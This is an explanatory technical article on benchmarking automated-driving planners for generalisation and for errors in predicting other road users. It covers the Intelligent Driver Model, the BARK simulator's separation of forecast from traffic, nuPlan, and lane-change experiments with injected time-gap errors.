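# Benchmarking driving planners on generalisation and on errors in predicting other road users

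## What a driving planner does and what it assumes about others

A driving planner is the software that decides how an automated vehicle will move over the next few seconds. From a map, a goal, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, it produces a trajectory, which is a timed sequence of positions and speeds. A lower-level controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Because other road users keep moving while the vehicle carries out its plan, every planner relies on some assumption about what they will do. This assumption may be an explicit forecast or a by-product of training, and it can be wrong. A planner can also encounter roads or traffic that its developers never tested it on. Engineers compare planners on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of simulated traffic situations with a common scoring rule.

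### One lane change

In dense traffic, a planner's ability to change lanes can depend on what it assumes about other drivers. *Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* (Bae, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car whose highway lane ends after 50 m at a stopped vehicle. The cars in the next lane creep along less than a car length apart, so no gap is big enough to enter. The car can change lanes only if a driver in that lane slows to make room.

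The ego vehicle is the car that has to merge, and the planner is the algorithm that drives it. The planner uses a prediction model to forecast what other road users will do. The simulated cars in the next lane are called traffic agents, and the code that moves them may not match the prediction model. A scenario consists of the map, the starting positions and the goal, which here is to reach the next lane within 40 seconds.

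At every step, the planner in this study drew 32 random sequences of acceleration and steering for the next 2.8 seconds, and the prediction model forecast how the surrounding cars would respond to each one. The planner discarded any sequence that brought the ego vehicle too close to a forecast position and scored the rest, mainly on how near they came to the target lane. It then carried out the first action of the best sequence and repeated the process. The forecast includes an assumption about whether the driver behind will yield. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes two ways to get this wrong. An overcautious planner gives way even to drivers who meant to let it in, so it never merges, while an overaggressive one collides with drivers who had no intention of yielding.

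Bae and colleagues gave each traffic agent a cooperativeness value between 0 and 1. At 1, the driver stops and waits when the ego vehicle edges over. At 0, the driver carries on unless the ego vehicle is already across its path. Values in between give the probability that the driver yields. The planner did not have access to this value. The researchers tested three prediction models: one that assumed constant speed, a neural network trained on simulated traffic, and a perfect forecast copied from the simulator. They ran each combination 100 times. When every driver was cooperative, the ego vehicle merged in time in 96% of runs with the constant-speed model, 99% with the neural network and 99% with the perfect forecast. When none was, the figures were 48%, 81% and 89%. The constant-speed model was therefore only 3 percentage points behind the perfect forecast with cooperative drivers, but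 41 points behind with uncooperative ones. No run ended in a collision, but the success rate does not measure how close the cars came. With cooperative drivers, the closest approach averaged 0.49 m with the neural network and 0.69 m with the constant-speed model.

A planner can also treat other drivers' behaviour as uncertain. The planner in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) keeps a probability distribution over how cooperative they are and updates it as it observes them.

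### Planners made of rules

Conventional planners rely on hand-written rules, search or optimisation. The simplest is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used it to reproduce traffic jams that they had found in data from German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed *v*, the bumper-to-bumper gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed Δ*v*, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's:

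$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Without its last term, the first expression is the acceleration on an empty road. It equals the maximum acceleration *a* at a standstill and falls to zero at the desired speed *v*₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, controls how late the falling-off comes. The last term is braking, which grows with the square of the ratio between the desired gap *s\** and the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in the desired time gap *T*, and a term for the closing speed, in which *b* is a comfortable deceleration. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, gave typical values for three kinds of car driver:

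| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed *v*₀ (km/h) | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Desired time gap *T* (s) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Standstill distance *s*₀ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum acceleration *a* (m/s²) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration *b* (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Real drivers vary widely around such values. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, an online guide to the formula, gives realistic time gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.8 and below, so a planner that predicts every driver's behaviour using a single *T* will be wrong about many of them.

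When a car approaches a stationary obstacle fast enough for the closing-speed term to dominate, that term makes the braking settle near *b*. Here Δ*v* equals *v*, so the braking is (*v*²/2*s*)²/*b*, where *v*²/2*s* is the constant deceleration that would just stop the car in time. If this required deceleration is below *b*, the car brakes more gently than it needs to and the requirement gradually rises. If it is above *b*, the car brakes harder than necessary and the requirement falls.

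The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can brake too hard when another car suddenly cuts in. Suppose two cars are both travelling at 80 km/h and one moves in 10 m ahead of the other. The gap is not shrinking, and most people would just ease off. But with the normal driver's values the desired gap is about 35 m, and the IDM formula gives a deceleration of roughly 16 m/s². Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, simulated this cut-in with braking capped at 8 m/s², the most they assumed physically possible, and the IDM car reached the cap. Their modified version braked at no more than a comfortable 2 m/s².

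The IDM covers a single lane. For lane changes, rule-based planners usually add MOBIL (Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes), which uses a car-following formula such as the IDM to compare accelerations before and after a possible change. A safety criterion rules out changes that would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit, typically about 4 m/s². The change must also be worth making, and a "politeness factor" sets how much the effect on neighbouring drivers counts against the changing driver's own gain (*An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, 2010).

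In the dense lane change, MOBIL's safety criterion never holds. The new follower would be almost touching the ego vehicle, so the formula would predict extremely hard braking and the planner would stay in its lane until a gap happened to open. MOBIL predicts how the follower responds to a completed lane change, but not how it might respond to a car that is only starting to edge over.

PDM-Closed, a stronger rule-based planner, won the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a benchmark built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), it forecasts the motion of other road users four seconds ahead by assuming they keep a constant speed. It then generates 15 IDM trajectories with different target speeds, scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the best score. It cannot change lanes.

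### Planners that search and planners that learn

Monte Carlo tree search, also a conventional method, tries out many sequences of decisions in a small simulation that the planner runs as it drives. *BARK* (Bernhard, Esterle and colleagues, 2020), which presents an open-source driving simulator of the same name, includes a version that can only change lane or stay in lane while holding a constant speed, accelerating or braking. Each iteration follows the tree of decisions tried so far to a promising point, adds an untried action, continues with random actions, and credits the outcome to every decision along the way. After thousands of iterations, the planner takes the action that has come out best. In one variant, the other simulated cars follow a prediction model, for instance an IDM with a particular *T*. In another, the search picks everybody's actions to improve the combined outcome for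 all the vehicles, which assumes that the other drivers cooperate.

A learning-based planner can be trained by imitation learning, which adjusts a neural network until its output resembles what human drivers did next in recorded scenes. Recordings are plentiful and the training is stable, but the method is weakened by covariate shift. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that small errors accumulate and carry the vehicle into situations absent from the training recordings.

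In reinforcement learning, the network, usually called a policy, drives in a simulator and receives rewards for things like reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. Its mistakes affect what happens next, so it gets practice in recovering from them. But it practises only with the simulator's traffic, which may be IDM cars or, in self-play, copies of the policy itself. Distelzweig and colleagues found that policies trained purely by self-play with standard rewards overfit to their training opponents. Many current planners are hybrids. For example, a network may propose a trajectory that hand-written rules check or refine.

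### A wrong forecast and the wrong training traffic

Bernhard and colleagues treat search as online planning and reinforcement learning as offline planning, and argue that the same kind of error affects both, even though a reinforcement-learning policy need not forecast anything. Suppose a search planner forecasts that the driver in the target lane keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds, but the actual driver keeps 1.0. The planner finds a merge that works in its forecast, but on the road there isn't enough space. A policy trained entirely among drivers with a 1.5-second gap makes no forecast, but it has learned to pull out when such drivers leave room, and a driver who keeps 1.0 seconds doesn't.

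Model mismatch is the difference between how other agents behave in the test and how the planner assumed or was trained to expect they would behave. The test traffic may differ from the search planner's prediction model or from the traffic the learned policy was trained on.

An engineer can inspect a search planner's forecast of other road users and swap in a better one without retraining. A learned policy's assumption about them is spread through the network's weights, and changing it generally means retraining with different traffic. The merging planner that tracks driver cooperation falls between the two, combining a learned policy with an explicit belief about other drivers that it updates.

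### Tests in which the traffic answers back

Whether a test can reveal a mismatch between a planner's assumptions about other road users and their actual behaviour depends on how the simulated world responds to the ego vehicle. In open-loop testing, the world does not respond. The planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a trajectory, which is scored on how close it comes to what the human driver did. A planner could closely match a recorded lane change without the test showing whether it would have coped if the driver behind had refused to yield.

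In closed-loop simulation, the proposed motion moves the ego vehicle, and the planner has to deal with the result. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Hagedorn and colleagues list nuPlan scores for PDM-Closed of 42 out of 100 in open loop and 93 in closed loop with replayed traffic. PDM-Open, a simple learned planner from the same developers, scores 86 in open loop and 50 in the same closed-loop test.

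Closed-loop tests still differ in the traffic they use. Non-reactive agents replay their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the planner starts the merge two seconds earlier than the human did, the car behind drives on as recorded, perhaps straight into it. Reactive agents respond. (Usage varies here: Bernhard and colleagues call a simulation with replayed traffic "open-loop", although the planner does control the ego vehicle in it.)

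The term "reactive" also covers a wide range of behaviour. The usual reactive agent is an IDM car, which responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. Hagedorn and colleagues note that these agents ignore a neighbour's attempt to change lanes, then brake too hard if the neighbour moves in anyway. In a dense lane change with plain IDM traffic, the planner therefore has no one to negotiate with. Bae and colleagues also built their traffic agents on the IDM, and had to add the cooperativeness value to get drivers who would make room.

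### The two questions

A developer wants to know whether a planner generalises, meaning that it still drives well on roads, in cities and in traffic other than those it was built for, and how its driving degrades as its model of other road users gets further from what they really do. Bernhard and colleagues combined these questions in 2020, writing that planning algorithms, conventional or learning-based, need to be "benchmarked on how well they generalize and cope with inaccurate prediction models". They called for doing this research "in deterministic environments", where the same start and the same actions always give the same result, so that chance cannot be mistaken for a difference between planners.

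The questions overlap, since drivers in a new city may well follow each other more closely than drivers in the old one. A simulator can test each question separately. To test generalisation to new roads, one can move the lane change to an unfamiliar highway and keep the drivers the same. To test the planner's model of other people, one can keep the highway and shorten the drivers' time gap from 1.5 seconds to 1.0.

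How a planner fails when its assumptions are wrong matters as much as how often it fails. Two planners might complete the same share of merges when their assumptions hold and lose the same share when they don't, but one might be left waiting at the end of its lane while the other collides. To find when these failures begin, a tester needs to know how wrong the planner's model of other road users is in each run. Bernhard and colleagues designed BARK so that one behaviour model, such as the IDM, can plan for the tested vehicle, forecast other vehicles or drive the traffic. The tester can therefore set the forecast and the traffic separately.

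## Separating the planner's beliefs from the simulated world

To set the forecast and the traffic separately, a tester needs two versions of every scene, the one that actually unfolds and the one the planner expects. In BARK, the simulator builds the expected version, so the tester can edit it, whereas in nuPlan any such version exists only inside the planner's code.

### One step of a BARK simulation

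BARK's simulated world contains the map, the static objects, the agents and a clock. Each agent has a goal and a behaviour model. The ego vehicle's behaviour model is the planner under test, and a surrounding car's might be the IDM. According to BARK's *Core Modules*, a page of the simulator's documentation, each time step has a planning phase and an execution phase. One step of a merge goes like this:

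1. BARK freezes the simulated world and derives an observed world from it for every agent. An observed world has its own map and cars, and a record of which agent is looking.
2. Each agent's behaviour model takes that agent's observed world and returns a trajectory, here a list of the times, positions, headings and speeds the agent wants, reaching at least to the end of the step. An IDM car needs one formula for this. A search planner may try thousands of action sequences first.
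3. Each agent's execution model turns the trajectory into the state that the vehicle really reaches.
4. BARK updates all the vehicles together, moves the clock forward and checks the result.

All agents move at once, so an agent's action can't depend on what the others do during the step. BARK's IDM cars assume that the car ahead keeps its current speed until the step ends. Each step lasted 0.2 seconds in the lane-change experiment of Bernhard and colleagues.

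The separate execution model would let a tester study a vehicle that fails to follow its own plan, but Bernhard and colleagues left controller errors to future work. Their execution model interpolates between the planned points, so inaccurate steering does not cause the crashes in their experiments. nuPlan, by contrast, passes every planned trajectory through a simulated controller and a simple model of the car's motion, partly to stop entrants from submitting movements that no car could make, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues explain in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

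### What the observed world hides

The planner's observed world includes the other cars, but replaces the code that actually moves each one with a prediction model that the tester chose beforehand. Bernhard and colleagues call the tester's choices of model the prediction configuration.

To create a mismatch, the tester might give the driver behind the space the planner wants to merge into a time gap of 1.0 second in the simulated world and 1.5 seconds in the observed world. A search planner tries out merges by running the observed world forward in time. In every trial, the driver wants 7.5 m more room at 15 m/s than the actual driver does. The planner returns the trajectory that worked best in these trials, and BARK carries it out among the actual drivers. At the next step the planner gets a new observed world with up-to-date positions but the same wrong time gap, so its forecast of what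 the other cars will do stays wrong.

The tester decides how much of the true behaviour model to hide from the planner. BARK can withhold the model entirely, so that the planner uses a substitute that the tester supplies. It can also give the planner the true model with altered parameters, as in the example. Altering the parameters produces an error of known size, because the predicted and true behaviour then come from the same formula with different parameter values.

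BARK can also simulate sensor noise and occlusion. A tester can shift a car by half a metre in the observed world, or leave out a car that a truck would hide. These are errors about where other road users are, whereas model mismatch concerns what they do next, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Karnchanachari and colleagues, for example, added noise to the positions and sizes of detected road users in nuPlan. The score of UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 out of 1. That is mildly reassuring about imprecise sensors, but both runs used the same kind of IDM traffic, so the comparison does not measure the effect of model mismatch.

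### Planners that revise their forecast

A tester can also hide the true driver model and let the planner infer what kind of driver it is facing. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) did this for a lane change in dense BARK traffic. The surrounding cars followed an extended version of the IDM with five varying parameters, including a desired speed between 5 and 15 m/s and a desired time gap between 0 and 1 second. The simulation drew a range for each driver in each trial, and a new value from that range at every time step.

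The planner knew the formula for the other driver's behaviour but not its parameter values. In one version, it divided the possible desired speeds into 16 bands and fixed the other parameters at the middle of their ranges. It kept a probability for each band, which it updated as it watched the driver, and within each band it planned for the behaviour that was worst for it. Over 200 trials per planner, this version reached its goal about as often as a search planner that Bernhard and Knoll gave the true models. Dividing the time gap into bands instead made lane changes quicker but less often successful. Using both parameters at once, which gives 256 combinations, didn't help, perhaps because the probabilities became unstable.

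The fully informed planner is a useful control because wrong forecasts can't explain its failures. In a second, more abstract experiment, nine agents had to cross a common point without colliding. The informed planner collided more often than the cautious one that had to guess, so some of the failures came from how the planner searched.

The lane-change result may not generalise to real traffic, though, because the planner's hypotheses and the simulated drivers used the same formula. The planner never encountered a driver whose behaviour the formula couldn't express, as it might on real roads.

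*Model mismatch* also changes during a run if the planner learns as it drives. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that predicts how its own movements will reduce its uncertainty about another driver, and uses this prediction to decide how long to keep probing and how cautious to be. The tester sets the starting error for such a planner, but the later error depends partly on the planner, so the tester has to record it throughout the run.

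### One interface, three jobs

Every behaviour model in BARK has the same function, Plan, which takes an observed world and a length of time and returns a trajectory, so the models are interchangeable. The IDM's role depends only on where the tester puts it. It serves as the planner in the ego vehicle, as traffic in the surrounding cars of the simulated world, and as the forecast in the surrounding cars of the observed world.

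BARK's *Models* documentation page lists ready-made models, including the IDM, MOBIL, constant acceleration, a rule-based driver for intersections, and a model that replays recorded trajectories. Another model, for neural networks, takes acceleration and steering from an outside program and turns them into a trajectory.

Because recorded drivers use the same interface, a tester can replace one of them and keep the rest. Bernhard and colleagues did this with a recording of a merge in Germany, where drivers from the two lanes must take turns. They replaced between one and four of the recorded drivers with the IDM, MOBIL or a search planner, and tried minimum distances to the car ahead from 2 to 5 m. Most combinations ended in a collision. At all four distances, the search planner replaced one merging driver without a crash but crashed when it replaced either of two drivers in the left lane.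 Nobody had tuned the models for this scene, and the replayed drivers couldn't react to them. Still, the experiment shows that a model can work with the interface and be unsuitable for the driving task.

Reuse can extend to the scoring too. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, used the same software monitors for traffic rules in their search planner and in its evaluation, so the planner optimised what the test measured. Reusing driver models in the same way gives a planner the right forecast. In BARK, the planner's copy of a driver model matches the simulator's by default, and the tester has to make them differ on purpose.

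### Whether comparison needs models one can read

Bernhard and colleagues argue for this design by claiming that a white-box approach to simulating agents, in which the tester can inspect a model's workings, is "the only way to compare multiple approaches on a scientific level". But they then require only that one should be able to use a behaviour model to plan, predict and simulate. A neural network can do all three through the Plan function even if nobody can inspect its workings.

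For models like the IDM, there is a good argument for the strong claim. Suppose one planner collides more often than another among drivers with a time gap of 1.0 second. The tester can put the correct time gap into both planners' forecasts and rerun the test. If the difference disappears, the forecasts caused it, and if it remains, something else did, perhaps how the planners weigh risk. This works only when the tester can read the parameter from the traffic and copy it into the forecast, which was impossible in the German merge because recorded human drivers have no time gap parameter.

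A comparison of planners can still be sound when the simulated traffic's behaviour isn't written down as rules. The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues includes traffic driven by SMART, a neural network with about a million parameters that learned to reproduce recorded motion, so nobody can look up how it will respond to a merging car. Every planner faces SMART in the same 1,000 scenarios, and the resulting ranking for that traffic is as legitimate as a ranking for IDM traffic. But the tester can't learn from it how large each planner's mismatch is, or what share of the failures the mismatch caused.

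Distelzweig and colleagues also built an intermediate model, a single network trained by self-play whose input includes ten weights that specify how much each part of the reward counts. Each simulated driver drew its own weights at the start of every training episode, so the network learned a range of driving styles. Fixing the weights selects a style, and the researchers chose three settings, which they call aggressive, normal and cautious.

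A neural driver can have adjustable settings, but a setting such as a reward weight describes what the network learned to value, whereas the IDM's time gap of 1.0 second describes how the driver behaves. The tester has to run the aggressive neural driver to measure what gap it keeps. It would also be hard to define a forecast that is "20% wrong" about this driver. A white-box model is therefore necessary for measuring and explaining a mismatch, but Bernhard and colleagues overstate the case when they require one for comparison as such.

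### When the planner itself is a neural network

A learned policy raises a different problem because it has no forecast for a tester to edit. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, trained a merging policy in BARK whose inputs were the positions, speeds and headings of the ego vehicle and the cars nearest to it. These inputs do not depend on the prediction configuration, so the network receives the same numbers when a tester changes that configuration.

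| What the tester changes | Effect on a search planner | Effect on such a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction model in the observed world | Different forecast | None |
| Positions or visibility in the observed world | Search starts from a wrong scene | Wrong input |
| Behaviour of the actual traffic | Forecast no longer fits | Training no longer fits |

The tester therefore has to create the mismatch between the training traffic and the test traffic. Bernhard and colleagues trained a policy among IDM cars with one time gap and tested it among cars with shorter gaps. They also tested a search planner that kept forecasting the original gap, so the two planners can be compared under the same mismatch.

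The test differs slightly between the search planner and the policy. A tester could give the search planner a false forecast without changing the traffic. With the policy, a tester can change only the traffic, and drivers who follow more closely are harder to merge between whether or not the policy expects them. A lower score then reflects both the surprise and the harder task. To separate the two, a tester would have to train another policy among the closer-following cars and see how well it does. Training took six hours in this experiment.

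The scale also needs training traffic with a definite setting. If a policy trained among drivers with time gaps from 1 to 2 seconds, a driver with a 1.0-second gap is not new to it. A policy trained by self-play has no time gap to measure from. *CaRL* (2025) reports that, on nuPlan, planners trained by imitation with non-reactive traffic scored 85 to 90 out of 100 against such traffic but had difficulty adapting to IDM cars. That is clearly a mismatch between training and test, but the difference between replayed humans and IDM cars can't be set as a number.

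Hart and Knoll examine a policy whose expectations nobody can read. While the policy is driving, the BARK simulator copies the current world several times. In each copy, one nearby car switches to a constant acceleration of −2, 0 or +2 m/s², and the policy drives on for one simulated second. The altered car ignores the traffic around it, so the tester can trace any change in the ego vehicle's path back to that car.

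Their policy drove poorly after training, with a 32% success rate and a 48% collision rate. The researchers then let it drive only when few enough of the copies ended in a crash, and otherwise handed control to a rule-based driver. Collisions fell significantly and the success rate stayed high. The copies show which neighbours a policy responds to and which sudden changes it can't handle. However, one second is short for a merge, and three accelerations cover only a small part of what drivers do.

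### nuPlan, where nobody sets the difference

nuPlan has no counterpart to BARK's prediction configuration. In the rules that nuPlan (2023) published for its planning challenge, a planner receives up to two seconds of history at each step, covering the ego vehicle's position and route, the other agents and the map. The framework that Karnchanachari and colleagues describe has room for an agent model that passes predicted trajectories to the planner, but the rules list no forecast among the inputs. An entrant who wants one has to write it.

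PDM-Closed, for example, forecasts that other road users will keep a constant speed. The forecast covers the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians and 10 bicycles (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*), but the cars in nuPlan's reactive traffic follow the IDM. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for a queue, the forecast places it 16 m too far ahead after four seconds, whereas if the car cruises, the forecast is right. The mismatch therefore varies between scenes and from second to second. The tester did not choose it and does not see it in the score.

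The mismatch between a planner's beliefs and the simulated traffic can also be suspiciously small. One of nuPlan's baseline planners uses the IDM to drive the ego vehicle, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give it an unfair advantage in traffic that follows a similar IDM. It scored 0.73 in non-reactive traffic and 0.76 in reactive traffic. Another planner, which drives straight ahead at constant speed and slows only when it exceeds a speed limit, went from 0.32 to 0.37. It shares no car-following assumptions with the traffic and gained slightly more, so reactive traffic may simply be easier to drive in, for instance because the cars behind brake. The warning is reasonable, but these scores can't show whether the IDM planner has an unfair advantage. A better test would vary the traffic's time gap while keeping the planner fixed.

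Researchers have since made it possible to swap out parts of nuPlan. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses replayed, IDM and SMART traffic, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with a learned reactive model. Both change the traffic but not the planner's forecast. *Closing the Loop* (2025) instead tries different prediction models inside a planner and keeps the traffic on replay, so the other cars behave identically in every run and only the forecast differs. Because replayed cars can't respond to the ego vehicle, this test misses wrong forecasts of how a driver will respond to a merge.

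### The comparison with other simulators in 2020

In 2020, Bernhard and colleagues justified BARK partly by what other tools then lacked. They wrote that CommonRoad, a set of benchmark scenarios for motion planning, only moved other vehicles along pre-recorded paths. CARLA, a simulator with realistic graphics and sensors, ran on a game engine that caused timing problems and non-determinism. SUMO could simulate traffic flow through large road networks, but its developers did not design it for benchmarking or for tracking the exact motion of each vehicle.

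The objection to CommonRoad is out of date, since *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering both interactive environments and ones with given trajectories. Karnchanachari and colleagues instead criticise CommonRoad for having few scenarios, all made by hand, and no real-world dataset of its own. They also criticise CARLA because its maps and agents aren't realistic enough. BARK's developers built a two-way link to CARLA that lets BARK's behaviour models control CARLA's vehicles.

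Newer simulators have adopted parts of the same idea. SMARTS 2.0, presented by Alban and colleagues, restricts the planner's view to what the ego vehicle could see past obstacles, and can turn any replayed agent into a reactive one. The restricted view limits what the planner knows about the scene, but does not set what it expects other drivers to do. BARK, published by Bernhard and colleagues, does let users set those expectations, but its developers no longer maintain it. Its code last changed in February 2024, though its open-source licence lets anyone continue developing it.

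## Injecting a prediction error of known size

In BARK, a tester can choose how wrong a planner's forecast is. The tester runs the same planner against traffic that departs further and further from the forecast, and plots how often the planner succeeds, crashes or gets stuck as a degradation curve. Bernhard and colleagues drew one in 2020 for a lane change on a crowded urban road. Their curve has only four points, but they set the size of the error at each.

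### The lane-change experiment

The ego vehicle had to move into an occupied left lane. The researchers drew the distances between cars at random from 20 to 30 m and the speeds from 40 to 60 km/h, and the IDM controlled every car except the ego vehicle. A run ended when the ego vehicle reached its goal or collided, or after 30 time steps (six seconds).

The experiment used two kinds of planner. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which predicted the other cars' motion with the IDM and ran 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 iterations before each decision. The other was a policy trained over 120,000 episodes with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

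In the baseline traffic, every driver had a desired time gap *T* (which BARK calls time headway) of 3 seconds. The search planner's forecast used the same value and the SAC policy had trained among such drivers, so neither faced a mismatch. The researchers then cut the drivers' actual *T* by 20, 40 and 80% without changing the forecast or the policy. Each of the four planner versions ran 600 scenarios at each of the four settings, for a total of 9,600 runs.

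### How the wrong time gap misleads a planner

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 m every second, so a driver with a *T* of 3 seconds aims for a gap of about 42 m to the car ahead, plus the standstill distance. But the cars in the baseline traffic started only 20 to 30 m apart, so the drivers braked to widen the gaps.

The table shows this calculation for a driver 25 m behind another car, with both cars travelling at 50 km/h. The other IDM parameters are Kesting and colleagues' values for a normal driver.

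| Cut in *T* | *T* (s) | Distance covered in *T* (m) | Driver's first response (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 42 | −2.9 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 33 | −1.4 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 25 | −0.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 8 | +1.1 |

If the car in front holds its speed for six seconds, a driver with a *T* of 3 seconds lets the gap grow from 25 to about 36 m. At 1.8 seconds the gap grows by only a metre or two, and at 0.6 seconds it shrinks to about 16 m. A planner that still forecasts with a *T* of 3 seconds predicts a widening gap in all three cases.

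The planner may keep waiting, because each new forecast shows the gap widening over the next second or two. The best plan is then always to stay in lane now and move over later, so the run can time out with the ego vehicle still in its own lane.

The planner may also move in straight away and count on the driver behind to make room. A 5 m car in the middle of a 25 m gap leaves 10 m behind it. For a driver with a *T* of 3 seconds, the IDM formula gives about 25 m/s² of braking, far more than a car can manage, so the forecast shows that driver dropping back as fast as possible. A driver with a *T* of 0.6 seconds wants only about 10 m and hardly slows. If the ego vehicle planned to brake after entering the lane to get some distance from the car ahead, the driver behind may run into it.

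### Collisions, timeouts and successes

Collisions became more frequent as the drivers' actual time gap moved away from the forecast. The number of search iterations also affected how the search planner failed. With 2,000 iterations, it often completed the lane change but also often crashed. Bernhard and colleagues explain that such a short search does not explore the worst outcomes, so a merge can look safe if the search never tries the sequence that leads to a crash.

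With 4,000 iterations there were few collisions and many timeouts. The search now found the crashes but no safe sequence of actions for reaching the left lane, so staying put scored best. With 8,000 iterations it found safe sequences, and the success rate rose greatly while collisions rose slightly.

Comparing the planners on collisions alone would therefore have favoured the 4,000-iteration version, which often failed to change lanes at all, while looking only at successes would have made the 2,000-iteration version seem good. The slope of a degradation curve can mislead in the same way. A planner that never leaves its lane will hardly ever collide, however wrong its forecast becomes, so its collision curve is almost flat. A flat collision curve is a good result only if the planner still completes the manoeuvre.

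The SAC policy had a higher success rate than tree search when the traffic matched its training, but its collision rate rose faster than tree search's once the traffic changed. The experiment does not isolate the reason, but a later BARK study of merging suggests a plausible one. Esterle and colleagues gave a search planner a forecast that matched the simulated traffic and saw almost no collisions. However, the versions without a safe-distance rule usually left little space to the car in front, because an accurate forecast made more space unnecessary. A policy trained 120,000 times among identical drivers could have learned to leave equally little space, which would work well until the drivers changed. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 2020 policy.

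Bernhard and colleagues also did not run a control in which a search planner had the correct forecast in the altered traffic, so some of the extra collisions may come from the harder task rather than the wrong forecast. This affects the comparison between the SAC policy and tree search less, since both faced the same traffic.

### Taking the place of recorded drivers

The second BARK experiment replaced recorded drivers with planners in the German merge, a recording from INTERACTION, a public dataset of dense traffic. This experiment also had a mismatch, but its size was not set in advance. In a zip-merge like this one, a car that goes out of turn is likely to hit another one further on.

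The researchers tested seven choices of which driver or drivers to replace. They used MOBIL and the search planner for all seven, and the IDM for the three that needed no lane change. They ran each combination with four settings of the minimum distance to the car ahead, for a total of 68 runs. Only 10 ended without a collision: 4 of 28 for the search planner, 4 of 28 for MOBIL and 2 of 12 for the IDM.

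The models failed for different reasons:

- An IDM car in the left lane has to leave enough space for somebody to merge in front of it. Replacing one particular driver, it managed this with minimum distances of 4 and 5 m and crashed with 2 and 3 m.
- MOBIL, when it replaced a driver who had to change lanes, sped up and moved in ahead of the wrong car if its minimum distance was small. The lane change itself could go well and the car still crashed at the end of the scene, because the cars were in the wrong order.
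- The search planner had no rule about order either. It also forecast the recorded drivers with an IDM that nobody had fitted to them.

The replayed drivers made all of this worse because they couldn't react. A run without a collision didn't necessarily go well, either. In some collision-free runs, MOBIL changed from the left lane to the right, so the scene no longer resembled the recorded one.

Esterle and colleagues later took starting positions from the same dataset but used the IDM and MOBIL to drive the surrounding cars, so that these could react. The planner had almost no collisions, which suggests that tree search can handle such merges. But they made the traffic reactive and matched the forecast to it at the same time, so the result does not separate the two effects. Good forecasts also did not ensure that the planner took turns. Most versions without an explicit zip-merge rule broke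 it in about a quarter of runs, while the versions that ranked the rule just below avoiding collisions, or just below keeping a safe distance, never broke it.

### What the four points leave out

The baseline of 3 seconds is unusually long. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, put even a timid driver's typical time gap at 2.0 seconds. BARK's 40% cut, to 1.8 seconds, still produces a fairly cautious driver, and the 80% cut, to 0.6 seconds, produces one who follows more closely than their aggressive type. Most ordinary drivers fall between these two settings, where the experiment has no data. It would be better to test 1.5 and 1.0 seconds as well before using the curve to judge a planner for real roads.

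The percentages also measure the error in a parameter, not in how a driver moves. In the worked example, the first 20% cut changed the driver's response by 1.5 m/s² and the second changed it by 1.1 m/s². These figures would be different at higher speeds or with wider starting gaps, so a "40% error" means little unless the scene is also described.

It also matters which parameter is wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), which is not about driving, adds noise of a set size to chosen variables in a planner's model of a small simulated world. In one task, noise on a variable that affected which goal the planner pursued cut its success rate to 82%. Of 240 episodes, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. Total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail. The equivalent for driving would compare an error in the time gap with an equally large error in, say, desired speed.

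*Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) reports results for a BARK planner that infers one parameter for each driver and fixes the rest. When the planner was joining a freeway in dense traffic, inferring desired speed instead of the time gap nearly doubled the share of time it spent within half a metre of another vehicle. In a left turn across lighter traffic, the choice made no significant difference. The sensitivity measured in BARK for the time gap in a lane change may therefore not apply to a turn.

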